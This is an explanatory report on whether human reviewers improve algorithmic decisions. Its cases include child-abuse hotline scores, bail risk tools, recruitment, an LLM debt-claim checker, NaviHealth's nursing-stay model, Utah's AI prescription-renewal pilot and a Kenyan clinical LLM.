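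On this account, a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacks any of these is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, which strengthens Green's complaint about scapegoats. People's own sense of responsibility may follow a similar pattern. In an experiment about supervising a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. This doesn't show that they were less responsible, since people can be at fault even when they feel blameless.

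The conditions only partly answer Green's doubts. They help an agency find out why a reviewer is failing and what to change. It can give him the documents if he lacks information, or shorten his shifts if he is exhausted. But Green doubts that such measures work well enough in practice, and a definition cannot show whether they do. Sterz and colleagues say a person has enough knowledge when she knows enough to achieve the aims of her oversight. To find out whether she does, somebody has to check whether she catches errors.

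The conditions are also useful for comparing the laws, most of which concentrate on power and information.

| Rule | Power to intervene | Access to information | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read with the 2018 guidance | Authority to change the decision | Competence, and all relevant data | No test | No test |
| UK Act of 2025 | Only through the word "meaningful" | Only through the word "meaningful" | No test | No test |
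| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overriding or stopping the system | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | Partly, through awareness of automation bias | No direct test |
| Washington State, facial recognition | Authority to override | Some transparency about the system | No test | No test |
| California privacy rules | Authority to change the decision | The output and other relevant information | No test | No test |

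The AI Act is the most comprehensive, but Sterz and colleagues find its list uneven. It mentions automation bias but not fatigue or motivation. It also calls for the reviewer to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention the input. The caseworker's problem was in the input, where a holiday payment looked like ordinary wages. The Act's fines may encourage organisations to comply, but they do little to show whether an individual reviewer wants to find mistakes.

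A court can examine a reviewer's working conditions more easily than her motives. A law could take into account how many files she handles in an hour, or whether she has to justify overrides but not approvals. Regulators could also require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers correct and how many they add. None of the provisions in the table expressly requires this, although Green would want this evidence before anyone used the system.

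## Screeners, judges and recruiters who may overrule a machine

Researchers can measure whether a person with the final say improves decisions, and some agencies and companies have given them the data they need. A child-protection hotline, several courts and a Danish recruitment agency use software that makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Some studies compare people who have the machine's advice with people who don't. Others compare the person's decisions with those the machine would have made alone. A reviewer can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

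### The hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have also seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how two statistical models produce the score. Both use county records on everyone connected with the report, including their dealings with welfare services and the criminal courts. One estimates how likely the county is to remove each child from home, and the other how likely someone is to report the child again. The tool turns each estimate into a number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest. If two siblings have removal scores of 6 and 11 and re-report scores of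 14 and 8, the worker sees 14. A removal score of 18 or more adds the label "mandatory screen-in", although the worker can still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

Workers took some notice of the score. They still screened in about 45% of reports, but chose more of those with high scores. Among reports whose data would justify the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

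The county later discovered a software fault that had made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were still close to the right value, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and could then see what workers had done when the score on the screen was wrong.

| What the worker saw | What the correct data showed | Share screened in |
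|---|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| The mandatory label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| The mandatory label | No label | 57% |

Workers were about twice as likely to screen in a report with a middling score if that score was an underestimate. The investigators' findings suggest they were right to do so. Of the middling-score reports they screened in, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, but only 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

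A family with a correct score of 16 may well need a visit, so the 57% is not an error rate. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because workers could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They would have no such clue if a model had the right data but made a poor prediction. These workers had also learned to read the records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether later recruits would do as well.

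### Race and the final decision

In 2022 Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues used the county's data to estimate what would have happened if it had investigated every child with a high score. They found that the tool alone would have produced a larger gap between Black and white children than the workers did. The county then sent them a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

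| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 10.8 percentage points smaller under the workers than it would have been under the tool alone. Some of that difference may arise because the tool alone would have led to more investigations of both groups, but the relative gap was smaller too. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated under the workers, compared with 36% under the tool alone. The workers' gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so they seem to have kept the score from widening the existing disparity rather than used it to reduce that disparity.

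A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%). In the corrected data, the workers were more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle which is more accurate. One difficulty is that an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal from home, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts. Workers also did not agree that the tool's targets were the right measure of their decisions.

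### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided part of this problem by using hospital records. In a trial covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of social workers in a large Colorado county could see a similar score for randomly chosen families but not for others.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is encouraging but would benefit from replication.

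The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. The Colorado tool summarises a family's history but leaves out the new allegation, which the team has just heard read aloud. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. Another child may get a high score from years of earlier reports even though the new complaint describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some searching through old records and left them more attention for what had changed in the family.

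In the trial, the teams did better with the score than without it. No group let the algorithm decide alone, since that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but that estimate depends on simulations.

### Judges with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Judges may use it when deciding whether to release someone before trial, or when sentencing. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these tools and found that most use fairly simple statistics.

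The scores are useful but weak predictors of reoffending. Given one defendant who went on to reoffend and one who did not, six pretrial tools would give the reoffender the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score. She may know something relevant that the tool does not record, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. But tiredness or the defendant's manner may also affect her judgement, and an override based on those can easily make the decision worse.

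The first randomised trial of such a tool with real judicial decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings there. At each hearing the judge chose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money, and a signature bond, which does not. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, recommended one or the other, and the researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw it.

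| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the machine's advice, the decision departed from it in about a quarter of cases, usually in the defendant's favour. The decision matched the advice in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the high agreement does not show heavy reliance on the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put agreement in the group with advice at 70%, which is close to the figure for the group without it.

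Seeing the advice did not change how often the judge made mistakes. The tool alone would have done worse at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with an LLM and got worse results, but their test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about newer models.

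Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. That judge handled cases both with and without the advice, so seeing the scores in some hearings may have influenced decisions in others. This second weakness is common. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool.

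### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are missing

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done after release without conditions. They cannot observe this for defendants the judge detained or required to pay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

Random assignment avoids part of this problem. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and m is the number in each group who would reoffend if given a signature bond. Nobody knows m, but it should be about the same in both groups.

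| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants given cash bail | 250 | 260 |
| Defendants given a signature bond who reoffended | 150 | 140 |
| Defendants given cash bail needlessly | 250 − (m − 150) = 400 − m | 260 − (m − 140) = 400 − m |
| Total mistakes | 550 − m | 540 − m |

In the first group, 150 of the m likely reoffenders got a signature bond, so the other m − 150 must be among the 250 who got cash bail. The rest of those 250 got it needlessly. The total number of mistakes depends on m, but the judge made 10 fewer with the advice whatever m is.

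Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case. If the judge imposed cash bail where the algorithm would have recommended a signature bond, we don't know what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. For missed court dates and violent crime, this range was enough to show that the algorithm made more mistakes than the judge.

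Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city without running an experiment. Such studies rely on courts assigning cases more or less at random to judges who differ in leniency. Suppose two judges each receive 100 comparable defendants. One releases 70, of whom 10 miss court or reoffend. The other releases 80, of whom 14 do. The ten extra releases account for about four extra failures, which suggests a risk of roughly 40% among defendants whom only the stricter judge would detain. With many judges, researchers can use these differences to estimate how the algorithm would have done in cases where a judge overrode it. They still need assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

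Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the 62 judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, only about six people, did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult when the case had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is not an especially good predictor of misconduct. The evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the Colorado trial, in which the teams heard an allegation that the tool ignored.

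The Dane County judge did better than the tool, but most judges in the American city did worse than theirs. The studies used different tools and measures in different courts, so neither result shows that judges or algorithms are better in general. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, trained a more complex model and estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7%. The judges in that study often released high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor.

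### Following the machine too much or too little

Judges overrule scores so often that they do not seem to have automation bias, unlike the radiologists who followed planted suggestions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in the court studies that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. In Virginia, a sentencing score lost influence over time.

The type of task may explain some of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer. Studies of forecasting more often find algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. A radiologist may assume that the software has found a tumour she missed, whereas a judge knows that nobody can be sure what a defendant will do next month.

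Advice can also change decisions without changing what the judge believes. In Kentucky, some bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. The economist Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's recommendation is not solely to blame if that person reoffends. If she is right, a human reviewer may use the machine to deflect blame, the reverse of Green's complaint that agencies blame the human for the machine's errors.

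Kentucky's results on race also differed from Allegheny's. An earlier version of Albright's paper reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges did not follow the advice equally for both groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges who departed from the sentencing score tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Letting people override a tool can therefore reduce its racial disparity or add to it, and an agency would have to check which is happening.

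### Recruiters and gender balance

Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency, gives its recruiters a list of suggested candidates for each vacancy. They can work through the list first or go straight to searching the company's database of more than 180,000 CVs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the candidates in 58,765 searches made between April 2023 and July 2025.

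The study measured fairness by comparing the selection rates of qualified women and men. If recruiters contact 20 of 100 qualified women and 25 of 100 qualified men, the ratio is 0.8, and a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The software's own lists were less balanced than those of recruiters who searched by hand. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Neither group of recruiters could see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

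The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. They may have used them more often for jobs where a balanced list was easier to produce, so the combination may not have caused all of the improvement. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study is evidence only about whom recruiters messaged. Employers could still hire unevenly from a balanced list.

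### An LLM that checks debt claims

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor win without a hearing. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. The county's court receives as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that buys old debts. It found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to enforce. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

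They then built a tool that uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to check seven legal requirements in each case. The tool extracts quotations from the files and confirms that they appear there before it writes a recommendation. A caseworker with such a tool could click on the fourth pay slip cited in a refusal and see whether it existed.

The researchers asked 66 law students to review cases and showed them the tool's recommendations in half of the reviews. Each student had up to ten minutes per case. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the right answer. Its first row is an average of the published figures.

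| Requirement | Tool alone | Students alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 92.7% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Date of last payment and time limit | 87% | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 93% | 90% | 91% |

The students were clearly more accurate with the tool, and about a quarter faster. The tool alone also beat the unaided students on every requirement. It is less certain that the assisted students improved on the tool, because the one-point average difference between them was not statistically significant.

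The review formula shows what that point would involve. On average the tool had an error rate (e) of 7.3%, and 6.3% of answers were wrong after review. Out of 1,000 checks, the students corrected about 10 more errors than they introduced:

1,000 × (7.3% − 6.3%) = 10

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. If they corrected 60% of them (c), they fixed 44 of the 73 errors. For a net gain of 10, they must also have changed about 34 of the 927 correct answers to wrong ones, a rate (f) of 3.7%. At 4.7%, they would have introduced as many errors as they corrected. When checking whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the students scored about two points below the tool, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

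That requirement is also a reason a court might care which errors remain as well as how many. In 18 of the reviewed cases, too much was requested. Students with the tool caught 17 of these, and students without it caught 11.

The experiment may understate what the tool could do for the court, since the students had a checklist to follow and more time than the court's attorneys. The court had granted all 92 requests in one part of the sample, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment. But the students used the tool for only a few hours, and someone who uses it every day might learn where it goes wrong, or might stop opening the citations.

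### The average across 106 experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about recent LLMs.

The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made a decision, such as whether a medical image showed a disease. Results were significantly better for tasks in which people created something, such as a piece of text, although few of the experiments covered these. Adding the AI tended to help when people alone outperformed it, whereas adding a person to an AI that outperformed people tended to reduce its accuracy.

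Grimon and Mills think the Colorado trial fits this pattern, since the social workers knew about the new allegation and understood what went into the score. The debt study fits less well, because the tool did better than unaided students, yet their involvement did not reduce its average accuracy. One possible reason is that checking a quotation takes much less effort than finding the right page among about 55. Many people who review machine decisions have no such shortcut and must work through the whole case again to find out whether the recommendation is wrong.

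## Health care: a person who signs, a model that acts alone, a model that checks the clinician

Doctors and nurses usually know enough to judge a case for themselves, but their employer can still penalise them for disagreeing with a machine. Reporters found this at NaviHealth, an American company that manages nursing care for insurers, where staff reviewed an algorithm's estimates but had to stay close to them. In Utah, doctors approve an AI system's prescription renewals, and the state may later allow the system to act without them. At a chain of clinics in Kenya, the clinician makes the decision and an LLM checks it for mistakes.

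### A nursing-home stay of 16.6 days

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65, and many of them get it through Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. After a hospital stay, such a plan may pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home as long as the patient meets Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020, uses a model called nH Predict to estimate how long the patient will need this care.

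According to The Hospitalist's summary of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the model takes a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares them with a database of 6 million patients, and produces a length of stay and a target discharge date. That makes it closer to a risk score than to an LLM.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter. nH Predict had estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days, and NaviHealth's staff repeatedly referred to its predictions when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Ross and Herman reported that a NaviHealth medical director cited the estimate while asserting that she had recovered too well to meet Medicare's criteria. She received the denial of coverage two days later.

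Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, which had hired NaviHealth, so her case is evidence about NaviHealth's methods rather than UnitedHealth's own plans. KFF Health News described a similar dispute at UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business. UnitedHealthcare cut short coverage for a patient named Sullivan although her medical team objected, and it did not answer detailed questions about why.

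Even a good estimate can't establish whether a particular patient still needs care. Suppose five similar patients need 9, 12, 15, 20 and 27 days. Their average is 16.6 days, so an estimate of 16.6 is exactly right for the group. If the insurer stops paying for all five at that point, one patient loses 3.4 days of necessary care and another loses 10.4. A reviewer is useful only if she can identify those two patients and let them stay.

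### Targets of 3% and 1%

NaviHealth's targets discouraged reviewers from doing that. Ars Technica, citing documents STAT obtained, reported that in 2022 the company told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that NaviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

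For a stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about 4 hours. STAT describes the 1% figure as an overall target, so it may have applied to a group of patients rather than to each one. Even then, a case manager with 20 patients and an average estimate of 16.6 days would have 332 projected days and a 1% margin of 3.3 days. If one patient stayed four days longer than predicted and the rest left on time, the manager would miss the target.

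According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), which discussed the series with its reporters, the physician reviewers above NaviHealth's case managers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time.

These reviewers could read the file and had the training to understand it, unlike the caseworker with forty seconds per claim. Their review was nominal because they could lose their jobs for using their judgement. A reviewer who never overrides the machine leaves its error rate unchanged. The target could also make the model look better than it is. If NaviHealth added these stays to its database, they would seem to confirm the model's estimates, because staff had discharged patients to match those estimates.

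### What the lawsuit has and has not established

Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the companies used the nH Predict tool to deny care that the patients' plans covered. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool for coverage decisions, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A NaviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the tool's predictions "are estimates only" and help with planning a patient's discharge.

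STAT's documents and interviews are strong evidence that the targets existed, but they do not prove that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. No court had ruled on whether it had by August 2026.

The plaintiffs also claim that the model has an error rate of 90%. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* explains that this is the share of appealed denials that the company or a federal administrative law judge reversed. Only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint.

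Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials and patients appeal 0.2% of them. That makes 200 appeals, of which patients win 180. Nobody has examined the other 99,800 denials. Taking the appeal rulings as correct, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere between these limits:

| If the 99,800 denials without an appeal were | Wrong denials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 180 | 0.18% |
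| All wrong | 99,980 | 99.98% |

The true figure is probably below 90%, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. But some patients with a strong case are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them. An outside doctor could estimate the rate by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A wrong denial does not always mean a wrong prediction, since the estimate for the group of five patients above was exactly right and still led to two wrong denials.

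The 0.2% figure also means that losing appeals gives the insurer little reason to change how it decides. In this example, it loses nine out of ten but has to pay for only 180 more stays.

The court has allowed part of the case to continue. The judge held that federal law displaces several of the state-law claims, but let the plaintiffs argue that the companies broke the terms of their plans, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), a summary on the legal research site Midpage. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that these include performance and pay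 records for care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether the targets affected what happened to patients.

In May the court reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to represent all affected patients as a class (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). On 10 August UnitedHealth asked for permission to change its defence so that it could rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator (UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026)). The patients objected a week later that the company had missed the deadline by more than a year (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)).

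### Prescription renewals in Utah

State and federal laws do not allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements to allow a trial, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial tests a system built by Doctronic, a health technology company. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to another 12.

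A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks her prescription with Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

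The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure and cholesterol, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections. A renewal cost $4 when the pilot began, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Under the agreement, doctors gradually withdraw from the decision:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | Position of the doctor |
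|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | In the loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Out of the loop, with a later check |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Out of the loop, with a later check of a sample |

Becker's reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. Reaching that threshold does not start phase 2 automatically. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the system must first show consistent safety. Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

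Even a perfect record with 250 patients would not rule out rare mistakes. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 1,000, and each patient renews one prescription. The chance that no such error occurs among the first 250 patients is:

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Even careful doctors would then have nothing to find. After phase 2, with 1,250 patients in total, the chance of seeing no such error would still be about 29%. In phase 3, a doctor would look at one dangerous renewal in ten at most.

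### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| What the system did | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not agree |
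|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (found this overly cautious) |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the 720 recommended renewals, leaving about 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because second doctors reviewed only the disputed cases, so their reviews could only raise it. If they had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them. However, the 65 requests for more information do not amount to 65 errors, because a doctor may ask for a recent blood test and then find nothing wrong.

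The doctors also judged the renewals from information the system had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. They worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent evaluation. The state's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, claims that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That comparison is useful, but agreement is only indirect evidence that patients are safe.

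The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months of operation. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot improved health or access to care.

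Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help the 87 patients whose cases did not need to go to a doctor, but the system might also approve some of the 193 cases that did. The published results do not show how many.

### Missing records

Doctors' main clinical objection is that a renewal needs a fresh medical assessment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The 11 of its 14 members who signed the letter also asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand.

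The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted part of the medical argument. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office noted that Surescripts can show which drugs a patient collected but not the patient's blood tests or hospital discharge notes. For example, a man who takes chlorthalidone for high blood pressure might have had a hospital test last month that showed low potassium. If he forgets to mention it, the system may have only a record that he has collected the same pill regularly for two years. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most for chronic conditions, which are the conditions the pilot covers.

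The office still decided against requiring access to full health records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office also argued that other routes are not much safer, since pharmacists may already give emergency refills from dispensing records, and doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record the reasons if they refuse.

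The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list, and more checks for several others. For two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. Proposing laboratory tests for several drugs on the list weakens another of the memo's arguments for the pilot, which is that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

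The doctor who knows the patient best may not catch some errors. Doctronic does not tell the original prescriber that it has renewed a prescription, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It sends the information to Surescripts, where the doctor's record system can retrieve it, but leaves the patient to tell the doctor. A pharmacist can also question a renewal, because Doctronic must label it as coming from an AI system.

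### Who controls the pilot

The day after the board wrote to request a suspension, state officials refused. Their main reason was that doctors were reviewing every refill, which kept the pilot at the normal standard of care. That defence applies only to phase 1, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected that the later phases would make human review occasional rather than continuous. The American College of Physicians opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

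In Bovens's terms, the medical board is a weak forum. It can question the officials and comment on the data, but it only advises the department and cannot stop the pilot. The AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it also negotiated the agreement, so it would be judging its own decision. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record one member saying in June that the question at the start had been how to do this rather than whether to do it. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

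The programme is growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. In its presentation, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### Who would pay for a wrong renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the AI office and the licensing division that arise from its work. But when the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, it found that the company claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Doctronic also denied that there was a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap for most patients would have been $200.

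The AI office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and drop the cap for renewals made under the pilot. Its later presentation lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements.

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which according to Becker's holds the system to the same standard as a physician. The agreement requires adequate financial resources but does not mention malpractice insurance. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the agreement unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured patient. She said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled such questions, mostly because no one has brought them to court yet.

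The agreement is clearer about the doctors. Each renewal may carry the name of a doctor who works for Doctronic and has never dealt with the patient. If this doctor relies on the AI and only serves as the named prescriber, the state's licensing division has agreed not to take action against him for unprofessional conduct. An injured patient may still be able to sue him, since the agreement preserves other legal remedies.

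### Clinicians who get a second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of medical centres in Nairobi that provide primary and urgent care 24 hours a day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a 2025 study of Penda's AI tool, says the company began with rule-based software, which used decision trees in the electronic patient record to remind staff about some common conditions. The reminders helped staff follow particular national guidelines but could not deal with the variety of cases a clinician sees in a day. Clinical officers, who treat patients without being fully qualified doctors, still had weaknesses in taking medical histories, making diagnoses and planning care.

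In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, an LLM tool that gave clinicians feedback on the current visit when they asked for it. The company noticed some improvements in care afterwards, and the 2025 study examined a later version. A clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to ask for feedback, so a tool that runs only on request will miss her mistakes.

The review formula also applies when the model checks the clinician, with e as the clinician's error rate. Suppose clinicians choose the wrong treatment in 200 of 1,000 visits. The model flags 60% of these errors (120 correct warnings) and 10% of the 800 good decisions (80 false alarms). If clinicians act on half of the correct warnings and a tenth of the false alarms, they fix 60 errors and introduce 8, so wrong treatments fall from 200 to 148.

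Better clinicians would get less useful warnings from the same model:

| Wrong treatments per 1,000 visits | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |

A clinician who finds that three out of four warnings are wrong may start dismissing them without reading them. The clinics could ask for fewer warnings, but then the model would probably miss more errors.

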